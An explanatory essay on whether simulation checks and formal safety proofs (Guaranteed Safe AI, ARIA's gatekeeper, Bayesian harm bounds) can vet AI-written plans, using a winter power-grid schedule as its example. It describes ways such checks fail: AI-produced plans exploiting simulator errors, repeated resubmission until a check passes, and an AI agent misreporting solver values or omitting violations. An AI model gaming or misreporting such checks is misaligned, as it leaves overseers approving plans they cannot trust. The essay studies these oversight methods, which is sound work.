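# Can simulated consequences be trusted to vet consequential AI plans?

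## What it means to check a plan in a simulation

A simulated check tests a plan in a model of the world before anyone carries it out. A computer program predicts what would follow, and a person or another program approves or blocks the plan based on that prediction. Electricity grid operators do this every day. The method has drawn attention in AI safety because AI systems now write plans too, and several proposals would require those plans to pass such a check. One of them, Guaranteed Safe AI, requires a mathematical proof that the plan is safe according to the model.

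In each case, the check shows what happens in the model, but the person approving the plan cares about what happens in the real world.

### A grid in a cold spell

Suppose the operator of a regional electricity grid expects a week of hard frost. An AI system proposes a schedule that sets, for every hour of the week, which power plants run, at what output, and how much capacity is kept in reserve. The operator first runs the schedule in a simulator, which predicts the week's cost and the number of hours in which some customers will lose power. If both figures are acceptable, the operator adopts the schedule.

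Existing systems already come close to this. *GridMind* (2025) describes a language-model agent that calls standard power-system solvers to find a low-cost dispatch, then simulates the loss of each transmission element in turn to find the most critical ones. *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (2026), a tutorial, recommends the same division of labour, in which the language model interprets the request and runs the workflow while a trusted solver produces the numbers.

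A *world model* is anything that takes a situation and an action and predicts what follows. In the usual notation it is a probability distribution $p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$, where $s_t$ is the situation at step $t$ and $a_t$ the action. For the grid, $s_t$ covers demand, weather and the condition of every plant and line at a given hour, and $a_t$ is that hour's instructions. The idea also applies to software agents. In *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the situation might be a web page, the action a click, and the prediction the next page.

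People can build a world model by hand from equations and rules, or a program can learn one from data. A grid model usually combines both approaches, calculating power flow from physics but estimating wind and the odds that a frozen plant fails from records. Where no trusted solver exists, as when a language model forecasts wind power, *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* allows only weaker checks: whether the number lies in a feasible range, whether it fits the historical data, and how large the forecast errors have been. A single prediction of lost supply can therefore combine inputs that deserve very different levels of trust.

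A *simulator* is a world model that can be run step by step in place of the real environment. A *rollout* is one simulated run, here of the schedule from Monday to Sunday. The *horizon* is how many steps ahead the model has to predict, here 168 hours. Longer horizons are harder because the errors of each step feed into the next.

A *plan* is a fixed list of actions, such as "run the river plant at 400 MW from six to nine on Tuesday". A *policy* is a rule for choosing each action based on observations, such as "start another plant whenever reserves fall below 2,300 MW". Real schedules mix the two, since operators start from a fixed list and depart from it when something breaks. A check that simulates only the fixed list leaves out the actions they improvise.

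An *optimizer* is any process that searches many candidate plans for the one that scores best. The AI in the example may itself be an optimizer or may call one.

Finally, the check needs a *safety specification*, an exact statement of which predicted outcomes are acceptable, such as "on average, no more than 0.1 hours of lost supply in the week". Suppose the operator runs 1,000 rollouts, each with different weather and breakdowns, and three end in a 40-hour blackout while the rest lose no supply. The average is 0.12 hours, so the schedule fails. If one fewer rollout had ended in a blackout, the average would have been 0.08 hours and the schedule would have passed.

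### Choosing, training and judging

*Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) separates three ways of using a world model. In planning, an optimizer compares candidate actions inside the model and picks the best. On the grid, the AI would try thousands of schedules in the simulator and submit the cheapest. In training, a policy learns inside the model, here through many simulated winters, and then runs without it. The policy can still carry the model's mistakes because it learned from them. In judging, the model only evaluates a plan that came from elsewhere.

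Checking a plan in a simulation means using the simulator to judge it. In theory this is the safest use of a simulator, because its errors have not influenced the schedule. For this use, Wang and colleagues require that the evaluator be sufficiently independent of the system it evaluates, and that the simulated conditions cover the range in which that system will operate.

A simulation check can easily lose its independence from the AI it is checking. If the scheduling AI trained in the operator's simulator, or in another one built from the same data, it has already adapted its schedules to the errors the check will make. The schedules will tend to pass for the same reason the AI proposed them. The operator believes it is judging the schedules, but most of what it sees results from planning or training in its own model.

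Resubmission has a similar effect even if the AI has never seen the simulator. Suppose the simulator wrongly passes 2 percent of unsafe schedules. If the AI submits a hundred different unsafe schedules, and their chances of passing are independent, at least one passes with probability $1 - 0.98^{100}$, or about 87 percent. An AI that learns something from each rejection would need fewer attempts. This can happen without bad intent, since most users would ask an assistant to keep revising a schedule until the warning disappears. Wang and colleagues similarly say of deliberate attacks that a test with one fixed attack on one fixed defence cannot support a claim about an attacker who knows the defence or can try repeatedly.

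The person running the check needs to know where the schedule came from and how many earlier drafts failed in the simulator, because the final passing result doesn't show either.

### Why run the check at all

Some actions cannot be tried out first. Nobody can repeat a cold spell to test the schedule before using it, and discovering a flaw during the real event can be disastrous. FERC and NERC's *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas* (2021), the inquiry by the US energy regulator and North America's grid-reliability body, describes a night on which operators had nine minutes to stop about 17,000 MW of power plants from disconnecting, which could have blacked out the whole Texas grid. They succeeded, but more than 4.5 million people in Texas still lost power during the event, and at least 210 people died.

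The other argument is that an experienced engineer who rejects the simulator and approves the schedule on instinct is also predicting what will happen. Epstein (2008) argues in *Why Model?* that anyone who ventures a projection "is running some model", usually one with hidden assumptions that nobody has tested. The choice is whether to write the model down. If it is written down, other people can repeat the calculation, compare it with past cases, and vary the assumptions to see which ones the answer depends on.

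This is a good argument against refusing to model, but a weaker one for believing the result. Epstein lists sixteen reasons for building a model other than prediction, but checking a plan relies on prediction. The explicit model is also not always the better one. The engineer may remember that the valves at a certain gas plant freeze in a north wind, while the simulator may not include valves. Epstein holds that models make judgement more considered without replacing it, which seems about right here.

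### What has to hold before a pass justifies approval

A pass is a good reason to approve a plan if six conditions hold together:

1. The model contains whatever matters to the outcome.
2. It predicts the effects of this particular plan correctly.
3. It still does so even though someone, or some program, picked the plan for its good score.
4. The score reflects what is good and bad about the outcome.
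5. The runs cover rare disasters.
6. The verdict governs what people and machines then do.

Each can fail while the other five hold, and the grid check then passes a schedule that it should have stopped. (The check can also wrongly block a good schedule. That has a price too, because in a cold spell some schedule has to run.)

A simulator can have every equation right and still treat the gas supply to power stations as a fixed input. In reality, the wells and processing plants that supply the gas need electricity. In February 2021 Texas operators cut customers off to save the grid, and most of the gas sites that investigators surveyed were not on the lists of critical sites that the cuts were meant to spare. According to FERC's *February 2021 Cold Weather Grid Operations* (2021), a preliminary account from the same inquiry, the cuts partly contributed to the fall in gas production, though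 how much is unknown. Sixty percent of the generating units short of gas had already run into trouble before the first cut, so frost and storm damage to power lines caused much of the shortage on their own. But a simulator that leaves out gas producers' need for electricity would approve a schedule whose fallback is a few hours of rotating power cuts, when those cuts could deprive other gas plants of fuel.

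A model may also have all the right parts and get their behaviour wrong. Many grid operators optimize their schedules in a simplified model, the "DC" approximation, which holds every voltage at its nominal value and ignores the energy that lines lose as heat. Baker (2019), in *Solutions of DC OPF are Never AC Feasible*, shows that no schedule from the standard version satisfies the full "AC" equations. The core of the proof is short. In the simplified model, total generation equals total demand:

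$$\sum \text{generation} = \sum \text{demand}.$$

A real network loses some power whenever power flows through it, so generation must exceed demand. No schedule can meet this requirement and also the simpler model's requirement that generation equal demand. In 5,000 runs on a small test network, Baker found that the gap widened as the load rose, so it is likely to be larger during a cold spell. Operators know about the problem and can correct this error by adjusting the schedule until it works in the fuller model.

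If Red Eléctrica, the Spanish grid operator, is right, the blackout of 28 April 2025 in mainland Spain and Portugal involved an error that is harder to catch. Its model included voltage control but wrongly assumed that power plants would do their part. Red Eléctrica's *The SO presents its report* (2025) says the company made its usual calculations for the day "always assuming that all groups comply" with their legal duty to help control voltage, and that the plants with that duty did not perform it. Power Technology reported its operations chief as saying that the calculations had shown sufficient voltage control. The company has an interest in this account, and a Spanish government report partly blamed the company's own miscalculation. The expert panel of ENTSO-E (2026), the association of European grid operators, found many interacting causes, including gaps in voltage control.

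The second condition does not require a model to be correct about everything, since no model is. Wang and colleagues call an error "decision critical" if it changes a safety-relevant relation, such as whether a plan is feasible, how it ranks, or how much margin it has. Overstating the cost of every schedule by 2 percent does not affect the check, but a two-degree error in the temperature at which a plant freezes may reverse the result.

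The third condition concerns how the plan was produced. Suppose the grid model is accurate on nearly everything but sets the restart time of one old plant at two hours, when in deep frost it takes nine. Past schedules rarely stopped and restarted that plant, so a test against past weeks finds almost no error. An optimizer then compares ten thousand schedules. Those that shut the old plant down every night and restart it for the morning peak look cheap and safe, and one of them wins. The model is wrong about this schedule, even though it was accurate for the ones people used to write. In such *model exploitation*, a plan scores well because the model is wrong about it, and does worse in reality than a plan that the model ranked lower.

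A simulation can predict a plan's consequences perfectly and still misjudge the plan if it scores those consequences poorly. The example counts hours of lost supply, which planners call loss of load hours. This measure treats an hour in which the grid falls 700 MW short the same as an hour in which it falls 20,000 MW short. The first figure is the worst point of the February 2021 energy emergency in the southern part of MISO, a grid to the east of Texas, and the second is the worst point in Texas. Another standard measure, expected unserved energy, accounts for the size of the shortfall, but it gives a megawatt-hour lost at a shopping centre the same weight as one lost at a nursing home. When the city of Denton lost its gas supply that week, it had to cut power to nursing homes and water pumping stations. A schedule with the fewest lost hours could put all of those hours at such places. Climate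 economists face the same problem with damage functions, the formulas that turn a rise in temperature into lost output.

For rare disasters, Texas again supplies the numbers. Before the winter of 2020–21 its grid operator, ERCOT, published an assessment of whether it would have enough capacity. This was little more than a table, and ERCOT did not offer it as a forecast of how likely each scenario was, but it did the job of a simple world model. FERC and NERC set out the harshest case that ERCOT ran, which combined extreme demand with extreme plant outages:

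$$82{,}513 - 67{,}208 - 13{,}953 = 1{,}352 \text{ MW in reserve}.$$

ERCOT had a separate scenario for very low wind, which removed 5,279 MW. It did not run all three stresses together, although it could have calculated the resulting shortfall of 3,927 MW from data it already had. The actual event was far worse than even this combined case. An average of about 34,000 MW of capacity was unavailable for more than two days, and without emergency measures demand would have peaked at an estimated 76,819 MW. Cold weather had already threatened grid reliability in the region in 2011, 2014 and 2018. A week's schedule that met the conditions of every scenario ERCOT ran would still have failed in the actual event.

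A check can meet the first five conditions and still fail on the last. For the day of the Spanish blackout, Red Eléctrica had scheduled ten plants to regulate voltage. One dropped out the afternoon before and was not replaced in time, according to an official analysis reported by Balkan Green Energy News, so the grid ran on a different schedule from the one planned. Using an AI agent to report the simulator's results adds another weak point. *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* notes that the agent can misreport a value or leave out a violation even when the solver has computed everything correctly. The operator then approves a summary that differs from the simulator's results. People can also read a bad result correctly and proceed anyway. MISO did combine high demand with low generation in its assessment for the same winter, and found a shortfall of 5,591 MW. It concluded that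 it would probably have enough supply for the demand it expected, and noted that the combination could cause operational challenges.

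## Proving a plan safe inside a mathematical model

Even if all 1,000 simulated frost weeks had ended without a blackout, the risk of one in the model could still be about 0.3 percent, because a schedule with that risk gets through 1,000 runs without a blackout about one time in twenty. More runs would reduce this uncertainty but not remove it. A mathematical proof can cover every case the model allows, and *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) bases a safety proposal on that difference. Its 17 authors include the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the physicist Max Tegmark.

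They object that testing can reveal unsafe behaviour but cannot show that none is left. OpenAI tested ChatGPT for months, yet users found ways around its safety measures within a day of its release. They argue that developers of AI systems that could do serious damage should meet the standard society sets for aircraft and nuclear plants, with a stated limit on risk and evidence that the system stays below it.

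### One schedule, from model to certificate

The proposal combines a world model, a safety specification and a *verifier*, which checks, ideally by proof, that a plan meets the specification according to the model. Here is how the grid operator might use it for the frost week.

Engineers first write the world model, probably with an AI system's help. They enter probabilities for some events, such as a 0.1 percent chance that a certain gas plant fails in any given hour. Where nobody knows the probabilities, they enter a range, such as two to twelve hours for the old plant to restart. The verifier must then show that the schedule is safe for every value in the range. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest the same approach for human behaviour, which they doubt anyone can model both readably and accurately.

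The operator then writes a specification that the probability of any power cut caused by a supply shortage during the week must be at most 0.5 percent. A plan can meet this limit completely, whereas a goal of minimizing cost could never be fully met because a plan can always be a little cheaper. Dalrymple and colleagues insist that a specification be fully achievable so that there is nothing to gain from optimizing further once a plan meets it.

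The AI then submits its schedule together with a *proof certificate*, a chain of reasoning that a program can check line by line. From the failure rates and the reserve in each hour, the certificate might derive that the chance of a shortage in any one hour is at most 0.002 percent. The chance that at least one of several events happens is never greater than the sum of their chances, so for the 168 hours of the week

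$$168 \times 0.002\% = 0.336\%.$$

The addition is valid even if shortages cluster on the coldest night, as they probably would.

Finally, the verifier checks every line of the proof and sends the schedule back if any line fails. Finding the proof may take a very capable AI system, but a few hundred lines of human-written code are enough to check it, according to Dalrymple and colleagues. The operator therefore doesn't have to trust the AI or follow its reasoning.

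A valid certificate establishes this: if the world model is right, the probability of the specified harm is below the limit. In symbols,

$$\max_{\theta \in \Theta} P_{M,\theta}(\text{harm} \mid \text{plan}) \le \delta,$$

where $M$ is the world model, $\theta$ is one choice of values from the permitted ranges $\Theta$, and $\delta$ is the limit, here 0.5 percent. Every term refers to the model. "Harm" also means only what the specification names, so a blackout from failed voltage control, like the Spanish one, would not count against this schedule at all.

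### Grades of model and proof

Dalrymple and colleagues grade world models by how much safety each kind would provide if people managed to build it. The grid examples in the table are illustrations.

| Level | World model | A grid example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; the assumptions stay implicit in the AI's training | The AI's schedule, taken as it comes |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | A neural network trained on past weeks |
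| 2 | A learned generator of causal models, tested on whether it gives enough credence to models that people wrote | A program that proposes accounts of how frost cuts supply, compared with the engineers' own |
| 3 | Causal models that human experts have fully audited | The engineers' model, with every assumption reviewed |
| 4 | Models formally verified as sound simplifications of physical laws | Power-flow equations with proven limits on their error |
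| 5 | None; the specification must hold in every possible world | "The software never orders a plant to start and stop at once" |

One system can mix levels, as a grid model would have to. Its model of power flow might reach level 4, while the odds of a plant freezing would come from records and expert judgement. If the verdict on a plan depends on those odds, modelling power flow rigorously does little to make the verdict more reliable.

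The scale for verifiers runs from 0, no quantitative guarantee, to 10. Levels 1 and 2 are ordinary tests, improvised at level 1 and standardized at level 2. Level 3 adds randomly varied scenarios, and the operator's 1,000 rollouts belong roughly here. At levels 4 and 5, automated tools search for failures, and at level 5 they also have access to the system's internals. Levels 6 and 7 use methods that would cover every case if they ran forever, and level 8 adds a figure for how much remains uncovered when they stop. Level 9 gives an upper bound on the true probability, relative to the model. Level 10 also requires a proof short enough for people to read. Strong guarantees need level 8 or higher.

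The frost certificate would be a level 9 proof about a world model that is level 3 at best. Someone could also produce a flawless level 9 proof about a level 1 neural network and call the schedule "proven safe", so anyone who receives a certificate should ask for the grades of both the proof and the world model.

### What model error does to the guarantee

The proposal's own definition requires the world model to cover every future effect that bears on the specification. A proof inside the model cannot confirm that it does. Dalrymple and colleagues answer that the model can carry its own uncertainty, and they give a simple case in a footnote. If the model is wrong with probability at most $\epsilon$ at each step, a plan proven to meet a specification over $n$ steps will meet it in reality with probability at least

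$$(1-\epsilon)^n.$$

For the frost week, $n$ is 168. Suppose the model is wrong in one hour out of a thousand, which would be very good. Since $0.999^{168}$ is about 0.845, model error could add up to 15.5 percentage points to the certificate's 0.336 percent failure probability. Keeping model error within the operator's 0.5 percent would require an $\epsilon$ of about 3 in 100,000. Showing that from experience, at the usual 95 percent confidence, would take more than eleven years of hourly predictions without an error, and most of those hours would have no frost.

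This figure is a worst case, because many model errors cause no power cut, but it still shows the relative scale. The verifier's work concerns the third of a percent, while the much larger number comes from evidence that a theorem can't provide.

Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that if an AI is dangerous because it can carry out complicated plans reliably, then sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. That doesn't quite follow, because an attacker needs only one plan that works, while the verifier has to put a limit on everything that could go wrong. The attacker's model also doesn't have to be one that humans can read or audit.

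### Dickson's objections and Ammann's replies

*Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Dickson, 2024) illustrates the gap between a model and the world with a Mars landing. Engineers at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory used formal verification to show that bugs in the onboard software would not make the Perseverance lander fail. Their proof did not cover the physical landing or the possibility of a defective transistor in the computer. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis that Dickson cites attributes roughly 20 percent of the failure risk to software, so even a perfect proof about the software would not reduce the other 80 percent.

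Nora Ammann, one of the 17 authors, defended the proposal in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025). Ammann accepts that the guarantees are about a model, but replies that a model can be *sound* without being exact. For example, a model that places a temperature below 50 degrees is correct whether the true value is 12 or 49. This is the best of the replies, and it solves the problem of the old plant's restart time, because a range of two to twelve hours includes the true time of nine hours.

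However, wide ranges can make it hard for any plan to pass. If engineers know that the gas supply may fail but not how badly, the range must run from full supply to almost none, and then perhaps no schedule passes. If they never thought about gas wells needing electricity, they won't write a range for it. One commenter on Ammann's post, who had attended the workshop where the paper was drafted, called it "risible" to claim that sound models can stay narrow enough to be useful. That seems too harsh for a grid, since engineers can set well-founded limits on line capacities and on how fast plants change their output. The objection is more convincing for human psychology, which another commenter asked Ammann to model.

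Dickson also doubts that anyone can measure the starting state of the world well enough. Researchers at Google needed years and 1.4 petabytes of data to map about a millionth of a human brain. Ammann answers that a model using ranges needs only limits on the starting state. This is right for a grid, where the operator has to know that a plant holds at least three days of fuel, and the exact tonnage hardly matters. But the limits have to be true, and the Texas operators' lists of critical gas sites were mostly incomplete.

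Dickson reads the advocates' guarantees as promises of a zero failure rate and says that honest engineering yields only estimates. Ammann calls this a false choice, because one can prove that a probability is at most 1 percent. Ammann reads the proposal correctly, but the proof guarantees only the arithmetic. If the 1 percent rests on an estimated failure rate for frozen valves, then it is also an estimate, and Dickson's underlying point still holds.

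Dickson also doubts that any guarantee will hold for more than short periods. Ammann replies that short periods can be enough. An advanced controller runs the system with a simple backup ready to take over, and the verifier only has to show that for the next couple of steps the backup could still bring the system to safety. This works well for a drone that can land. A power grid in cold weather is harder, because the operator must decide now about a plant that takes nine hours to restart, and a two-hour guarantee is too short to cover the restart. The grid's backup, rotating power cuts, may also make the gas shortage worse.

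Dickson and Ammann disagree most sharply about biology. Dickson argues that proving a DNA sequence harmless would require simulating whole human bodies for years, when the leading simulation of 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of one minimal cell. Ammann proposes a cruder test, which checks whether any protein that a virus makes could get it into a human cell. If none could, the virus cannot infect people. The test would block some useful gene therapies, and Ammann concedes that it is beyond current capabilities. Because it checks only for viral entry, it would also miss a harmful sequence that someone inserted directly into a cell's DNA with gene-editing tools, a possibility that Dickson's essay raises.

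Steve Omohundro, another co-author, suggests a way around the problem in a comment under Ammann's post. A biosafety board would list the permitted sequences, and the proof would show only that the synthesis machine makes nothing else, which is far easier to prove. Whether the permitted sequences are safe would be left to the board's judgement, which the proof doesn't cover.

Dickson's last worry is whether the machine we are using is the one described in the proof. Ammann suggests using cryptographic methods on tamper-resistant hardware to tie a certificate to a particular system. These would confirm that the operator received the certified schedule, but would not ensure that the power plants follow it.

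Ammann limits the claim to fields with solid science and little chaos, naming electrical grids as a good fit and ruling out chatbots. Ammann would also monitor the running system and switch to a cautious backup when observations depart from the model. The critical commenter objects that monitoring would be pointless if one really had a guarantee. Monitoring makes sense if the guarantee holds only while the model matches the system, but then "guaranteed safe" is a misleading name for it.

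### Bounding harm across many models

Ammann's main reply keeps one model and loosens it, while Bengio keeps many models and weighs them by the evidence. Each candidate model $T$ gets a Bayesian probability $P(T \mid D)$ given the data $D$, and this probability rises when the model predicts the data well.

Suppose three models of the grid survive. The favourite has a weight of 70 percent and puts the risk of a power cut at 0.1 percent. Another has 25 percent and predicts a risk of 0.4 percent. The last includes the link between power cuts and gas production, has a weight of only 5 percent because past winters rarely tested that link, and predicts a risk of 20 percent. The weighted average is

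$$0.70 \times 0.1\% + 0.25 \times 0.4\% + 0.05 \times 20\% = 1.17\%.$$

The schedule passes the 0.5 percent limit under the favourite and fails on the average.

Even the average may be too mild, because if the gas model is the true one then the risk is 20 percent. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024), Bengio and colleagues therefore look for a model that is both cautious and plausible, meaning that it predicts a lot of harm and still has appreciable weight, and use its prediction to decide whether to reject an action. A line of algebra shows why weights can limit the harm. No term in the average is negative, so the true model's weight $w^*$ times its predicted harm $h^*$ cannot exceed the average $\bar{h}$, and

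$$h^* \le \frac{\bar{h}}{w^*}.$$

If the true model has at least 5 percent of the weight, the real risk is at most 1.17 percent divided by 0.05, or 23.4 percent. This bound is loose, but an operator would want to know it before approving the schedule.

The argument works only if the true model, or something close to it, is among the candidates. If all three models had left out the gas link, they could all have given a low figure and been wrong. Exact Bayesian inference is also usually intractable, so Dalrymple and colleagues suggest training neural networks to sample from the candidates, with an error that shrinks as computing power grows. An approximate sampler could easily miss the model that matters here, which has 5 percent of the weight.

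This still seems better than trusting a single model, because a minority view among the engineers can stop a schedule as long as someone has written that view down.

### What became of the gatekeeper

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) set out to build much of this in a £59 million programme. The programme's founding thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), described a "gatekeeper", an AI that models the consequences of another AI's actions and keeps that AI within agreed limits. The proposed demonstrations included balancing electricity grids. A successful demonstration was meant to persuade scientists, and eventually governments, that powerful AI should run only with such a gatekeeper.

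ARIA had planned to give a non-profit £18 million for the machine-learning part, according to its *Safeguarded AI* page, which now lists that part as cancelled. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple writes that ARIA stopped the selection shortly before applications closed. General-purpose models were improving so quickly that Dalrymple expected them to acquire many of the needed skills anyway.

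In the May 2026 version of *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann, the new programme director, writes that timely international consensus on gatekeepers has become less likely. The £18 million has gone to tools for mathematical modelling and proof, with cybersecurity as the initial focus. The list of possible applications still includes scheduling power plants. For climate, epidemic and economic models, Ammann suggests that verifiers may have to check consistency instead of correctness. That would guarantee much less, since a consistent model can be wrong throughout.

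These reasons concern the speed of AI progress and the politics of agreement, not whether a grid model can be good enough, so the change of course is weak evidence against the original idea. It does show where the programme expects proofs to be useful first.

### Why software is the easy case

A compiled program is a list of instructions, and the verifier can examine the same list that the processor will run, so nobody has to estimate how the instructions behave in physical conditions such as frost. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that its model Claude, working with the company Theorem, proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Such proofs used to take experts years. According to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026), the proofs for these libraries total 180 million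 lines.

The proofs described in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) apply to inputs under 64 MB in a modelled environment of Linux on a RISC-V processor. Under those conditions, programs that enter the libraries at 239 specified points finish without a crash, memory error or failed assertion. The more widely used x86 processors are harder to model. Leip's *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (2026) presents a proof that covers a whole Linux program on x86, and notes that proving things about the finished binary removes the need to trust the compiler. Such proofs still rely on a model of the physical machine, and Dalrymple and colleagues mention that attackers have broken into verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware.

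The specification limits these proofs as well. A library that unpacks a file incorrectly but never crashes would satisfy a no-crash specification. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is very optimistic about formal verification but takes little comfort from hearing that a system is "formally verified", because people use the term to mean such different things.

Proving that software does no harm elsewhere would require a model of every other system it might reach. A commenter on Dickson's essay imagines a program that sends a series of innocent-looking requests and happens to trigger an unknown bug in somebody's database server. The same difficulty applies to an AI agent with internet access and to a grid schedule that may starve a gas field of power. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds accordingly welcomes AI-written verified software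 but denies that it can replace work on AI safety.

### What cheap proofs change

In 2024, Dickson expected AI to help with proving but modelling and specification to remain the hard part. That looks right so far. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026), a post from a verification company, says that as proofs have become easier to produce, the bottleneck has moved to specification, modelling and the choice of assumptions. In the frost example, an easier proof would not reduce the 15.5 percent from model error.

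Making proofs easier to produce could indirectly reduce model error, because some errors come only from simplifications made to save effort. For example, the "DC" approximation ignores losses in power lines, partly so that a computer can handle the model. If proofs were easier, the operator could try to prove the plan safe in a fuller model, over wider ranges of values, or in each of twenty rival models. If someone discovered on Tuesday that the model omits a link to the gas system, a new proof covering the rest of the week might be ready on Wednesday. Operators could also prove that the simulator's code correctly implements its equations, which would remove one source of error.

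The engineers' time then becomes the scarce resource. In a 2026 thesis, Ammann expects trust to concentrate in "the specs and surrounding assumptions", which people must still audit. The thesis includes funding for tools that show them hidden assumptions and counterexamples. An AI can write a million lines of proof overnight, but someone who knows the old plant still has to judge whether a restart could take longer than twelve hours.

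Easier proofs also make repeated attempts easier. In Dalrymple's 2024 design, AI systems submit their outputs to the proof checker and revise them until they pass. Dalrymple later argued that a proof checker is much harder to game than a set of tests, because a proof must hold in all cases. That is true within the model, and resubmitting an invalid proof will not get it past a sound checker. But model exploitation is still possible, because the lowest-cost schedule with a valid certificate may depend on a range the engineers set too narrow. If the old plant can take fourteen hours to restart, longer than the range allows, that schedule could cause a blackout even though its certificate is valid.

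## Deciding what the model has to contain

An engineer reviewing the grid model can notice that the range for the old plant's restart time is too narrow, because the range is in the model. Something the model leaves out is much harder to notice, so whoever runs the check has to decide early which variables, people and companies the model will include, and how long a period it will cover.

### Drawing the boundary

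One way to decide what the model must contain is to start from the harm in the safety specification and work backwards. In the frost week, a shortage of supply traces back to the gas wells that need electricity, and then to the schedule itself, which helps determine who loses power. If a plan can change an input, the model shouldn't hold that input fixed. River flow can come straight from a weather forecast because no schedule affects it.

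This usually produces more candidates than anyone has time to model. Wang and colleagues propose a sensitivity test to find which omissions from the model's description of the situation would change the decision. The operator can do a crude version before building anything. Suppose engineers agree that 1,000 MW of rotating power cuts would remove at most 300 MW of gas-fired generation a few hours later. The operator subtracts the full 300 MW and runs the schedule again. If the schedule fails, the gas link belongs in the model; otherwise, a detailed gas model can wait.

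The simulated time span matters too. A schedule that drains the reservoir behind the river plant by midnight on Sunday looks cheap and safe if the simulation stops then. Wang and colleagues warn that useful short-term predictions don't show that a longer-term safety condition holds. The operator could simulate a second week, but the predictions for it would be less reliable. Requiring the reservoir to be at least 40 percent full at the end is probably better, although someone then has to justify the 40 percent from outside the model.

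### Building by hand or learning from data

A hand-built model depends on its builders knowing which mechanisms matter and describing them well enough. Its great advantage is that other people can read the assumptions they made. An omission usually appears as a constant that should be a variable, or as a missing connection between two parts of the model. A reviewer can check each fixed input to see whether the plan could change it.

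Knowing what a model has to contain is sometimes enough to rule it out before anyone runs it. Parker (2020), in *Model Evaluation*, gives the example of a climate model with a "slab ocean", which has no internal ocean dynamics. Such a model can't show how those dynamics will change as greenhouse gases rise, and we can know this without comparing its output with data.

Using a learned model means assuming that its data contain the relevant situations and actions, and that the patterns in the data will continue to hold. The model can pick up a link that no engineer thought of, as long as the link appears in the data. But the data may cover a situation thoroughly and still contain few results of a particular action taken in it.

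They can also mislead about causes. Suppose the grid has diesel generators that operators start only when a power cut threatens. Power cuts occurred in 10 of the 100 hours when the diesels ran, and in 5 of the 5,000 hours when they didn't. A model fitted to these records may predict a 10 percent risk with the diesels on and 0.1 percent with them off, so a schedule that never starts them looks very safe. The model would still predict ordinary weeks well, because in those weeks operators start the diesels for the same reasons as before.

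Zou (2026), in *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, makes the same distinction for driving. A model may learn that poor visibility is associated with collisions, but a safety engineer needs to know how the risk changes when visibility gets worse. Wang and colleagues cite research in which more accurate next-step prediction did not reliably come with better control. They add that realistic output from image and video models can hide wrong physics.

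The omission in the diesel example shows up if the operator holds the situation fixed and changes one action. The model then predicts that starting a working generator makes a shortage more likely, which an engineer would reject at once. This test catches effects with the wrong sign, but it is much less useful when an effect has the right sign and half the right size.

Combining a learned model with a hand-built one is usually sensible for a grid, where the physics of power flow is well known but customers' habits are not. It does add an assumption, though, about how the parts fit together. Suppose the learned model gives a 5 percent chance of almost no wind on Thursday evening, and the hand-built one gives a 4 percent chance that a large gas plant freezes. If the simulator draws the two events independently, both happen in 0.2 percent of runs. If the same mass of cold, still air causes both,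 the true probability could be as high as 4 percent, twenty times the simulator's figure, even if each model is right about its own event.

### Enough for the task, too little for safety

Learned models often keep only the information that helps with their task. MuZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind, plans with an internal model that predicts rewards and good moves without reproducing the board. This is enough in a game because the score covers everything that matters. Wang and colleagues point out that two histories can be equivalent for predicting reward but differ in information needed to choose a safe action.

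Suppose two winter evenings have the same demand and fuel prices, and 2,300 MW in reserve. On the first, the reserve is spread over twenty plants with their own fuel tanks. On the second, it all sits in four gas plants on one pipeline, so a single broken compressor could remove the whole reserve. Any given schedule costs the same on both evenings, so a model trained to predict cost can treat them as one situation.

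Suppose the risk of a power cut is 0.1 percent on the first kind of evening and 1.9 percent on the second, and that nine evenings in ten are of the first kind. A model that can't tell them apart will at best report the average:

$$0.9 \times 0.1\% + 0.1 \times 1.9\% = 0.28\%.$$

If the limit is 0.5 percent, the check passes both evenings, although the second should fail. The 0.28 percent figure is correct on average, so comparing predicted with actual power cuts over all evenings would not reveal the error.

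The remedy is to consider harm as well as cost when choosing the model's variables. Here, that means recording which plants share a pipeline. Asking the program to predict power cuts along with costs may not be enough if the records contain only a few power cuts. Wang and colleagues also caution that a feature's irrelevance to reward is no evidence that it is irrelevant to safety.

### People who respond to the plan

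A valve freezes at the same temperature whatever the operator's policy is, but households and companies may change their behaviour when a policy changes. This can invalidate a relation that a model has estimated from their past behaviour. The economist Robert Lucas made this argument in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976) against the large statistical models that economists used to compare government policies.

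Such a model predicts next period's economy $y_{t+1}$ from the present economy $y_t$, the policy settings $x_t$ and random shocks $\varepsilon_t$:

$$y_{t+1} = F(y_t, x_t, \theta, \varepsilon_t).$$

The parameters $\theta$ describe how people behave, such as how much of an extra dollar they spend. Economists estimated $\theta$ from past data, then changed $x_t$ in the model to see what another policy would do. Lucas objected that people's behaviour depends on their expectations, which depend on the policy. $\theta$ should therefore be written $\theta(\lambda)$, where $\lambda$ is the rule the government follows. A simulation that changes the rule but keeps the old $\theta$ assumes that people are unaware of the change.

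Inflation was the main example. In a simple model that Lucas sets out, suppliers see the price of their own product before they know how far prices in general have risen. They mistake part of any unexpected inflation for higher demand and produce more:

$$\text{output} = \text{trend} + k \times (\text{actual inflation} - \text{expected inflation}).$$

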